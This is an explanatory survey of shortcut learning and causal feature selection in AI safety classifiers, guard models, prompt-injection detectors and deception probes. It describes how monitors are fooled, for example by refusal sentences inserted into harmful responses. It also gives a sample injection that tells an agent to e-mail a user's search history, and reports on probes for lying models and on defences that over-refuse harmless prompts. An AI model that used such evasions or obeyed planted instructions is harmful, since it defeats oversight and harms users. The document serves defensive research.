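# Causal feature selection and shortcut learning in safety classifiers and monitors

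## Safety classifiers, monitors and shortcuts

A safety classifier is a learned model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer language models run these classifiers alongside the main model because training the main model to refuse has so far not stopped determined users from getting around the refusals. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with the label only in those examples, such as the layout of one collection of malicious prompts. Causal feature selection is a family of statistical methods that keep only the input features causally related to the label. Researchers hope that a classifier restricted to those features will keep working when conditions change.

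### What the systems take in and put out

A guard model is a safety classifier built on a language model. It judges prompts, responses or prompt-response pairs against a written safety policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces one of the most widely used designs to Llama Guard, a 2023 model that treated moderation as an instruction-following task over a list of risk categories. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives a template of this kind, in which the input contains a task description, the unsafe categories and the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe text, the violated categories on the next.

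The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a guard model that adds a third verdict, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". It covers text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies, and an operator can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For responses, the model also reports whether the assistant refused. A streaming version scores a response token by token, so an operator can stop it partway through.

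A monitor is a classifier that runs alongside a deployed system and raises an alarm. A guard model can do this job, at a price: checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Their cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the model's activations (the internal numbers a language model computes for each token). The model computes these anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra expense. Take a text of $n$ tokens and let $x_j$ be the list of activations for token $j$ at one chosen layer. The simplest probe learns a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and computes

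$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the alarm goes off.

*PGuard* (2026) calls systems that use the protected model's own signals "native" and separate safety models "external". Some deployments combine the two types. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 determines which exchanges go to a second classifier, and the final verdict is based on the average of both scores.

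Researchers mostly report the quality of such scores as AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. AUC involves no threshold, which makes it a poor guide to how the alarm will behave. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works through the arithmetic: if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, the task has a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. In one of Gao's experiments on tool-using agents, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. (Thirty-eight is a small sample, two short of the minimum Gao had fixed in advance.)

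Individual activations are hard to interpret because one number usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second learned model that re-describes the activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ with most of its entries at zero:

$$z = \mathrm{act}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

where "act" is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse-autoencoder feature. In the version that Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, $z$ has 131,072 entries against 4,096 in $h$. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers look at the texts on which it is largest, and often they find a recognisable pattern such as e-mail formatting. A probe can take $z$ as its input instead of $h$, and its weights then attach to patterns that a person can inspect. That a feature stands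 for a single concept remains a hypothesis in each case.

### Shortcuts and changed conditions

The standard account of shortcuts comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules work only on the training data. Others also work on new test data from the same distribution, and some of these still work when the data differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution but fails on data from a different one.

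Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the arrangement is removed. At least three rules fit the training images equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), so testing on similar images can't show which one the network learned. The same problem affected a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

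So whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where the classifier will run. If every future scan came from the original hospitals, the metal token would remain a good predictor. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" rule depends on who is judging.

They partly blame training that rewards any feature sufficient to separate the classes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) makes the same criticism of guard models, arguing that a model trained only to produce a label can rely on the most discriminative fragments of a text and may then block harmless prompts that contain unsafe-looking words. The Qwen Team tried to prevent this by generating prompts in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the verb "make" could not predict the label. Pairing helps with the cues that developers think of, but measured failures of guard models and probes suggest that many others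 remain.

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in deployment. Kramár and colleagues list several that matter for a commercial chatbot, including shifts from short prompts to very long ones and from single questions to conversations. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a month or a dataset, whose distribution may differ from that of others. Fomin treats each public dataset in a collection of prompt attacks and harmless prompts as a separate environment. Of the 17 datasets in his main comparison, six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a feature that identifies one of those eleven datasets also reveals the label. To correct for this in evaluation, he uses a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out.

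### Causal graphs and the Markov blanket

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. A parent of the label is also called a causal driver, and an input that is an effect of the label is called an anti-causal feature.

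Arrows leave traces in data through conditional independence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once $Z$ is known, $X$ carries no further information about $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) links this to the graph by assuming that each variable, given its parents, is independent of every variable that is not downstream of it.

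*Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer and also stains the fingers yellow, so yellow fingers predict cancer in patient records. Among people with the same smoking habits, the stain adds no information about cancer. In the paper's graph, smoking and genetics are parents of lung cancer, and coughing and fatigue are its children. Allergy has no arrow to or from cancer but also causes coughing, and the literature calls such a variable a spouse. Knowing whether a patient has an allergy doesn't help predict cancer on its own, but it does help if the patient coughs, because an allergy would explain the cough.

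The label's parents, children and spouses make up its Markov blanket. Given these, no other variable adds any information about the label. Strictly, any set with that property is a Markov blanket and the smallest is the Markov boundary, but *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), like many other papers, uses "blanket" for the smallest set. The blanket is unique if the graph accounts for every independence in the data and leaves out no common cause of its variables. Classical causal feature selection searches for all or part of the blanket.

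Yu and colleagues also claim that causal features make predictions robust. They say that smokers now avoid staining their fingers, so a model built on old records of yellow fingers will fail where one built on smoking will not. This argument works well for smoking but much less well for coughing, which is also in the Markov blanket and which a new cough medicine could change. The Markov blanket is suited to making the best prediction while conditions stay the same, which is a different aim from making a prediction that survives a change.

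Schölkopf and colleagues explain that the effect of a change in the data depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If the input causes the label, a change in how often each input occurs gives no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation the classifier has learned. They call this covariate shift. If the label causes the input, as when the intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, then $P(Y \mid X)$ changes with how common each label is. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers fall into the second case.

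### A prompt-injection detector

Prompt injection is an attack on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will process, such as an e-mail or a web page. In one case from Fomin's collection, a user asks an agent for the details of a laptop in a web shop. The product description contains instructions to fetch the user's Google search history and e-mail it to an outside address.

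Let the label $Y$ be whether a text tries to turn an agent against its user. Four inputs could help a detector to predict it, and they might hang together like this:

$$A \rightarrow Y \rightarrow K \leftarrow F, \qquad A \rightarrow L$$

| Input | Meaning | Relation to $Y$ | In the Markov blanket of $Y$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | the text asks for an action outside the user's task | parent | yes |
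| $K$ | attack-style wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions | child | yes |
| $F$ | formatting typical of one dataset | spouse, through $K$ | yes |
| $L$ | length of the text | shares the cause $A$ | no |

This graph is one possible illustration, and nobody has established that prompts work this way. If the labels come from annotators who react to the wording, the arrow between $Y$ and $K$ should be reversed, and it matters a lot whether the label is a cause or an effect of the text. The middle of the graph has one input upstream of the label and another downstream, as in the setting of *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018).

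Length ($L$) is the most obvious shortcut of the four. Asking for an extra action takes extra words, so $L$ predicts $Y$ in training, but it gives no further information about $Y$ once $A$ is known. The detector will raise false alarms on long, harmless documents.

Formatting is subtler because it can be independent of the label and still help predict it when combined with wording. Suppose half of all texts are attacks and, independently of that, half have the dataset's formatting. Without the formatting, attack-style wording appears in 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless texts. With it, the figures are 90% and 60%, because the formatting wraps every text in a template full of commands. A text with attack-style wording is then an attack with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.1)$, or 89%, if the formatting is absent, and $0.9/(0.9+0.6)$, or 60%, if it is present.

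If attackers change their style so that the 80% falls to 10%, the wording no longer helps identify attacks in unformatted text, where the probability of an attack given that wording drops from 89% to 50%. The relation between $A$ and $Y$ does not change. Across these two periods, $A$ alone is therefore an invariant feature set, meaning a set of inputs whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, while the full Markov blanket is not. Even an algorithm that recovered the blanket perfectly would give the detector two inputs that can fail.

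In a real benchmark, formatting can also predict the label directly. If some datasets are wholly malicious and others wholly harmless, an example's source dataset determines both its formatting and its label. If nobody recorded the source, it acts as a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both an input and the label. The graph above has no node for this variable.

$A$ is also difficult to obtain in practice, because no dataset includes it as a ready-made column. A detector receives tokens or activations, and whether a request falls outside the task depends on what the task was. The laptop text contains no threats and doesn't mention ignoring instructions, and its request would be ordinary if the user had made it. $A$ therefore has to be estimated, perhaps from a sparse-autoencoder feature or another model's judgement, and the estimate may itself depend on wording.

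### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers on classifiers and monitors use the word "causal" for claims that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that an input causes the label, as $A$ does in the example. Removing the request for the search history from the laptop text stops it from being an attack. A cruder injection is still an attack without its attack-style wording, as long as its request remains. This claim is about how texts get their labels, regardless of which classifier is trained on them, and causal feature selection is based on it.

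Another is that an input causes the classifier's output. Among the methods that Moraffah and colleagues review, one sets an input $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$, averages the resulting output $\hat{y}$, and subtracts a baseline obtained without the intervention:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[\hat{y} \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}.$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that someone sets the value rather than just observes it. Anyone who can edit the inputs and run the classifier can estimate this quantity, but it does not show whether the classifier is right to respond. A detector that has learned length as a shortcut will show a large causal effect of $L$ on its score even though $L$ has no effect on the label, so a large effect can be a symptom of a shortcut.

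The remaining claim is that a direction in the monitored model's activations causes its behaviour. Researchers test this by intervening inside the network. In an interchange intervention, they copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. A probe's accuracy is not enough to establish causation. Fomin notes that a feature's contribution to the probe's score is not a causal intervention on the underlying model, and Gao also distinguishes predictive value from evidence of a causal state. Gao adds that the activations are a fixed function of the input the model has received, so they contain no information about the label beyond what is in that input. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract at that layer.

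How well a direction in the agent's activations separates the training classes does not show whether it affects the agent's behavior, or vice versa. A direction that encodes one dataset's formatting may separate the classes almost perfectly even though removing it would not change what the agent does. Another direction may cause the agent to obey whatever instruction it has just received. Suppressing that direction would block the attack, but it would be useless to a detector because it is just as active when the instruction comes from the user.

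## Shortcuts found in prompt and response classifiers

Shortcuts usually enter training data by accident, through the way developers collect examples, for instance when harmful texts come from one source and harmless texts from another. Training on such data does not favour the cue the developers intended over any other difference between the sources.

### Which of two equally good cues a classifier learns

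Researchers trained classifiers based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. A classifier can separate these texts perfectly by checking either the language or whether the text is code. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, where the two rules give opposite answers, the classifiers sorted the texts by language.

They ran the same kind of contest between 37 features of text, including formality, emotional tone, harmful advice and lying. For each pair they measured how far a classifier leaned towards one feature on the conflicting texts, in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability). A single strength score $s$ for each feature predicted most of the results:

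$$\text{lean towards } A \text{ over } B \;\approx\; s_A - s_B.$$

The scores work much like chess ratings. Scores fitted without a given pair still predicted that pair's winner in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models, in which training adjusts all of the language model's weights, and in 96.5% for probes. Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. Harmfulness did better in a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters.

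For probes there is a short mathematical explanation. Suppose a passage's averaged activations equal a common baseline plus a vector $u$ for Spanish or $-u$ for English, and a vector $v$ for code or $-v$ for prose. Spanish code then lies at $u+v$ and English prose at $-u-v$, so the weights of a strongly regularised probe point roughly along $u+v$. Spanish prose lies at $u-v$, and its score is

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

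If $u$ has length 3 and $v$ has length 2, the score is 5, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more, whether or not that feature defines the task. Making the other feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence of a passage false, shifted the probes by only about 0.2 log-odds units on average, while many comparisons had margins of 5 to 20. Fine-tuned models shifted by about 3.7 units. They also mostly moved towards the intended feature when the instructions named it, but naming it had little effect on probes.

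The texts in this experiment are synthetic, the correlation in training is perfect, and AI agents did most of the work under human direction, so the exact figures are tentative. The ranking of features seems more reliable, at least for probes, because it was almost the same in four other language models. If it holds for real training data, a safety classifier will tend to rely on style and format rather than the property it should detect whenever both predict the label equally well.

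### When the dataset gives away the label

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign texts include ordinary e-mails and questions. His main classifiers are linear probes on the activations of four language models.

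Researchers usually evaluate such a probe with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so a probe can raise its score by recognising which dataset a text came from. The leave-one-dataset-out test prevents this but requires training one classifier per dataset. Fomin trained 17, after merging two datasets that used the same system prompt.

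| Language model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points.) The gap doesn't show up on a conventional test set either. When Fomin tested the Llama-3.1-8B probe on the official test portions of six datasets whose training portions were used to train it, the AUC was 0.997.

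The probe's accuracy on datasets left out of its training varies widely. On Mosscap, the password-extraction set, accuracy falls from 99.5% on the official test portion to 79.4% when the set is left out. On SafeGuard, it falls only from 97.9% to 96.7%. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet when each is left out in turn, the probe catches 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. Results on one language model also don't reliably predict results on another. The Llama-3.1-8B probe catches 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none.

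Some of the gap may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset also removes any type of attack that only this dataset contains, so the probe may fail because it never saw that type in training. The AUC in the table also pools the scores of 17 different classifiers, so it compares malicious texts scored by one classifier with harmless texts scored by another, and those scores may not share a scale. The best threshold for separating the classes ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on a third. This problem hardly arises in cross-validation, because the five classifiers train on nearly the same mixture. AUCs calculated within single datasets avoid it, but they range from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contain both classes, so the probe is still far from reliable on some datasets.

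The eleven datasets that are wholly malicious or wholly harmless are an obvious possible cause of the gap. Fomin tested this by restricting the comparison to datasets with both classes and dropping one that was 95% malicious. The gap on the remaining five was 12.5 points, so it isn't confined to single-class datasets. But this check seems to change only which datasets count towards the average. If the single-class datasets were still in the training pool, the probe could have learned from them the rules that failed elsewhere.

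### Measuring dependence on one dataset

A linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features has one weight per feature, which makes it possible to see how much each weight depends on a particular dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

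A feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3 when datasets A, B and C are left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. The smallest gives $r_j = 0.15$, so nearly all of the weight depends on C. A feature whose weight changes from $-1.0$ to $-0.9$, $-1.1$ and $-0.8$ has a retention of 0.8. If a weight changes sign, the ratio is negative, and Fomin's calculation sets it to 0.

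He calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, this flags 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. The share also depends on how many features are included. At a cutoff of 0.5, the method flags 25% of the top 20 features and 43% of the top 200.

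At least eleven of the 14 flagged Llama features depend on single-class datasets. Eight of the 14 are active about equally often on malicious and harmless texts, which already makes them suspicious. The other six are active much more often on malicious texts, so a developer who checked only whether features separate the classes would have kept them all. But one of these six keeps only 3% of its weight when a single dataset is left out.

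Retention measures stability across environments without using a causal graph. A feature that responds to a real type of attack will score badly if only one dataset contains that type. A formatting habit shared by several malicious datasets will score well, because when any one of them is removed, the others still keep the feature's weight high. A low value is a good reason to look at the texts that activate a feature, but it can't establish whether the feature is an artefact.

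Fomin also uses retention to adjust explanations. Feature $j$ ordinarily contributes its activation times its weight, $z_j w_j$, to a text's score; the adjusted contribution is $z_j w_j r_j$. The adjustment changed the 20 leading features for 98.1% of 1,000 texts. One of his examples suggests why some filter is needed. The probe rightly flags a role-play jailbreak in plain English, but the third-largest contribution comes from a feature associated with non-English or encoded text. Fomin leaves to future work the question of whether people judge the adjusted explanations to be better.

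Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a text came from, to test how easily a classifier could exploit dataset identity. It was right 96.6% of the time on sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% on raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. This shows that the information is available, but not that the safety probe relies on it. Comparing the two classifiers' weights gives more direct evidence of reliance. The 16 directions in activation space that best identify datasets account for 9.2% of the length of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin does not attribute the gap to the features he flagged, because removing them barely changed the AUC and none of seven attempted repairs closed the gap.

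### Refusal wording in guard models

Guard models that judge responses have a different problem, which comes from how their training data is built. Developers typically get harmless responses to harmful prompts from a safety-trained model, which refuses, and harmful responses from a model without safety training, which complies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how refusals are labeled in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on these sets is given almost no examples of harmful responses that include a refusal, although a response can easily contain both a refusal and dangerous instructions.

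Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six model families on 282 harmful responses. They inserted three short refusal sentences into each response, one at a time, changing nothing else. A response counts as a failure if the guard had labelled it harmful and at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict to "unharmful". For comparison, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal. The table shows the percentage of all 282 responses that failed when the sentence was inserted at the start. The last column refers to a repair described below.

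| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentence | Non-refusal sentence | Refusal sentence, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
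| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | not tried |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 | not tried |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of these responses without the refusal sentences, so adding them undid more than half of its correct detections. At the other end of the scale, the figures for Qwen3Guard-8B correspond to 17 failures with a refusal sentence and 11 without one, which is weak evidence that it is especially sensitive to refusals. The effect also appeared when the sentence was in the middle or at the end of a response, and smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. More complete refusals had a larger effect. In one series on WildGuard, failures rose from 4.6% for a fragment to 21.4% for the whole sentence.

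The two guards with few or no excess failures were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer an alternative instead of just refusing. This fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut. But the nine guards differ in many other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain any of them on balanced data, which would be the decisive test.

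Feng and colleagues used the five guards that also report whether a response is a refusal to check whether guards called altered responses "unharmful" because they misclassified them as refusals. When a refusal sentence changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In the remaining cases, the guard called the response harmless without newly classifying it as a refusal.

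Feng and colleagues tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining their weights. They gave each attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens) and each neuron a gate that is either open or closed, and learned a pattern of gates $M$. The network with gates $M$ has to reproduce the guard's original outputs on ordinary examples. The network with every gate reversed, $1-M$, has to reproduce the mistaken verdicts. Training minimises

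$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{corr}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{corr}}(M) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sc}}(1-M) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}},$$

where the first two terms measure the errors of the two networks and the third keeps the reversed one small. Components that end up in the reversed network are then switched off for good. They made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard. The procedure takes a few hours on one graphics processor and adds nothing to the cost of running the guard.

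The mean failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The gates were trained only on sentences at the start of a response, but failures at other positions also fell, as did failures on a dataset not used in training (from 17.0% to 4.0%). The average F1 score on unaltered responses barely changed. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful responses caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Recall on genuine refusals dropped from 98.9% to 96.9%.

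For Llama Guard 3 1B, precision fell much more than F1. Recall rose from 64% to 77% while F1 slipped from 66.8% to 65.3%, which implies that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. On the test set's 1,406 unharmful responses, that means false alarms rose from about 80 to roughly 170. Part of the apparent repair may therefore be that the model became more likely to call any response harmful, which would make its verdicts harder to flip whatever sentence was inserted. Such a general shift seems unlikely to explain the result for WildGuard, where precision fell much less (from about 87% to 81%) and failures fell more. The results also depend heavily on which components the method can switch off. When Feng and colleagues limited it to neurons in WildGuard, the failures disappeared, but F1 fell from 75.9% to 41.6%.

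### Surface cues in defences against prompt attacks

The refusal shortcut lets harmful text through, whereas the shortcuts in defences against prompt injection mostly make them reject harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies both separate detectors that screen prompts and StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for fine-tuning the main model to resist injected instructions. The training examples for such defences tend to be repetitive, and the attack often comes late in the prompt and uses stock phrases.

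To test whether position affected refusals, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%, respectively. The undefended models refused at most 4% in either position.

StruQ uses special delimiters to separate the user's instruction from accompanying data and trains the model to prioritise the instruction. Ignoring a second task is close to the defence's intended behaviour if that task appears in the data, but it is an error if the user asked both questions. The refusals are therefore evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that the test prompts made clear that both questions came from the user.

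To test whether the detectors were sensitive to particular words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. They compared the percentage of these prompts that the detectors rejected with the percentage rejected in a much larger collection of ordinary harmless prompts. They then removed the words and tested again.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-associated words | Same prompts, words removed |
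|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, which reaches 49 points for Lakera Guard. But those columns contain different prompts, so the difference also reflects any other ways the 113 prompts are distinctive. The last two columns give a cleaner comparison. The words account for about 30 points of ProtectAI's false refusals and 11 of Lakera Guard's. Deepset rejects nearly everything with or without the words, and it also flagged 82% of harmless texts in Fomin's tests. The effect was smaller and less consistent for the fine-tuned models. On the prompts with attack-associated words, SecAlign raised Llama-3's refusals from 7% to 16% but lowered Mistral's from 3% to zero.

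The third bias that Li and colleagues describe is poor performance on topics missing from the defence's training data. As evidence, they report that average accuracy fell on three sets of exam questions, for example from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama-3 with SecAlign. They did not compare familiar with unfamiliar topics, so the fall could equally reflect general damage to the model's reasoning. It may also not be a separate finding, because five of the six averages match those from the two-question prompts, where refusals of the second question had already lowered accuracy. On questions placed first, Llama-3 with SecAlign did slightly better than the undefended model on one set (30% against 28%) and worse on another (55% against 68%).

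In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026), two members of the same team, tested defended models as agents. They used 61 harmless technical texts in which security vocabulary has a legitimate purpose, such as documentation about changing a setting. Llama-3 refused none of them without a defense, 70.5% after StruQ training, and 24.6% after SecAlign training. The corresponding rates for Mistral after training were 54.5% and 36.1%.

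Li and Zhao also examined the first step of 97 harmless agent tasks, before the agent had read any outside material. Undefended Llama-3 produced a valid action in 97% of cases, compared with 53% with SecAlign and 23% with StruQ. They attribute all the failures to shortcut learning. That is plausible for SecAlign, whose failures were all refusals. But most of StruQ's failures were malformed outputs, and it seems more likely that the model had lost some ability to follow the tool format than that it was reacting to suspicious text. Defence training also doesn't always have this effect. Meta's own version of SecAlign, built on Llama-3.1-8B, produced a valid first action in 95% of the tasks.

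## Shortcuts found in probes on model activations

A deception probe uses a language model's activations to detect whether the model is lying to its user or misleading them in some other way. Training one requires examples of the model doing this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that such examples are hard to get from a model that has had no training in deception. Developers therefore usually tell the model to lie or supply the lies themselves. With either method, the deceptive examples tend to differ from the honest ones in other ways besides being deceptive.

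### Training a deception probe

To train an honesty probe, developers start with two sets of examples that are supposed to differ in honesty. In one common recipe, they put the same true scientific fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They record activations while the model processes the fact but leave out its last five tokens, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The words are identical in both sets and the only systematic difference is the earlier instruction, so the probe learns which instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which the inserted responses state nothing true or false, so none of them is a lie. Probes of this kind still separated the two instructions.

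Other contrasts between truthful and deceptive replies remove the instruction to deceive but introduce another possible shortcut. Hollinsworth and colleagues used DolusChat, a set of scenarios where an AI system holds awkward information, such as news of a data breach, and a user asks about it. In one version of their data, the model wrote both the truthful and the deceptive reply, and any instruction to deceive was present only while it was writing. The probe therefore can't just detect that instruction in the prompt. But the deceptive replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 242 tokens and the truthful ones 291, so length could help the probe tell them apart.

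The developer then picks a layer, often the one where a probe does best on held-out examples from the same collection. Those examples share the confound, so this rule can favour a layer where the confound is easy to read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) retrained eight earlier probes. For two of them, the rule led to layers 4 and 5, which are very early in the network, and the paper used layers 22 and 36 instead. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) excludes the first 30% of layers from this choice to avoid confounds from the system prompt.

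A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. At the last token of the prompt, a model told to lie has already processed the instruction, while a model that will lie unprompted has not yet written anything. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that a probe for unprompted lies had an AUC of 0.604 at that position and 0.981 on the tokens of the reply. Averaging scores over a whole reply can hide a short lie in mostly honest text. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses the highest-scoring token instead, which avoids this problem but makes longer texts more likely to get a high score.

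Last comes the fit. With $h_i$ for the activations of example $i$, and $y_i = 1$ for deceptive and $-1$ for honest, most developers choose the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the two class averages, and this makes the effect of a confound easy to work out. Let $d$ be the shift in activations when the model lies and $c$ the shift when it is under an instruction to lie. If every lie in the training data follows such an instruction, then $w = d + c$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $d$ has length 1, $c$ has length 3 and the two are at right angles. Compared with an ordinary honest answer, the score of an instructed lie, of a true answer given despite the instruction, and of an unprompted lie rises by

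$$(d+c)\cdot(d+c)=10,\qquad (d+c)\cdot c=9,\qquad (d+c)\cdot d=1 .$$

With the alarm threshold at 5, halfway between the training classes, the probe flags the true answer and misses the unprompted lie. It could still rank unprompted lies slightly above honest answers, so its AUC might look acceptable.

### Role-play and reversed cues

Role-play is a difficult case for these probes because a language model can speak as a character whose beliefs are plainly wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

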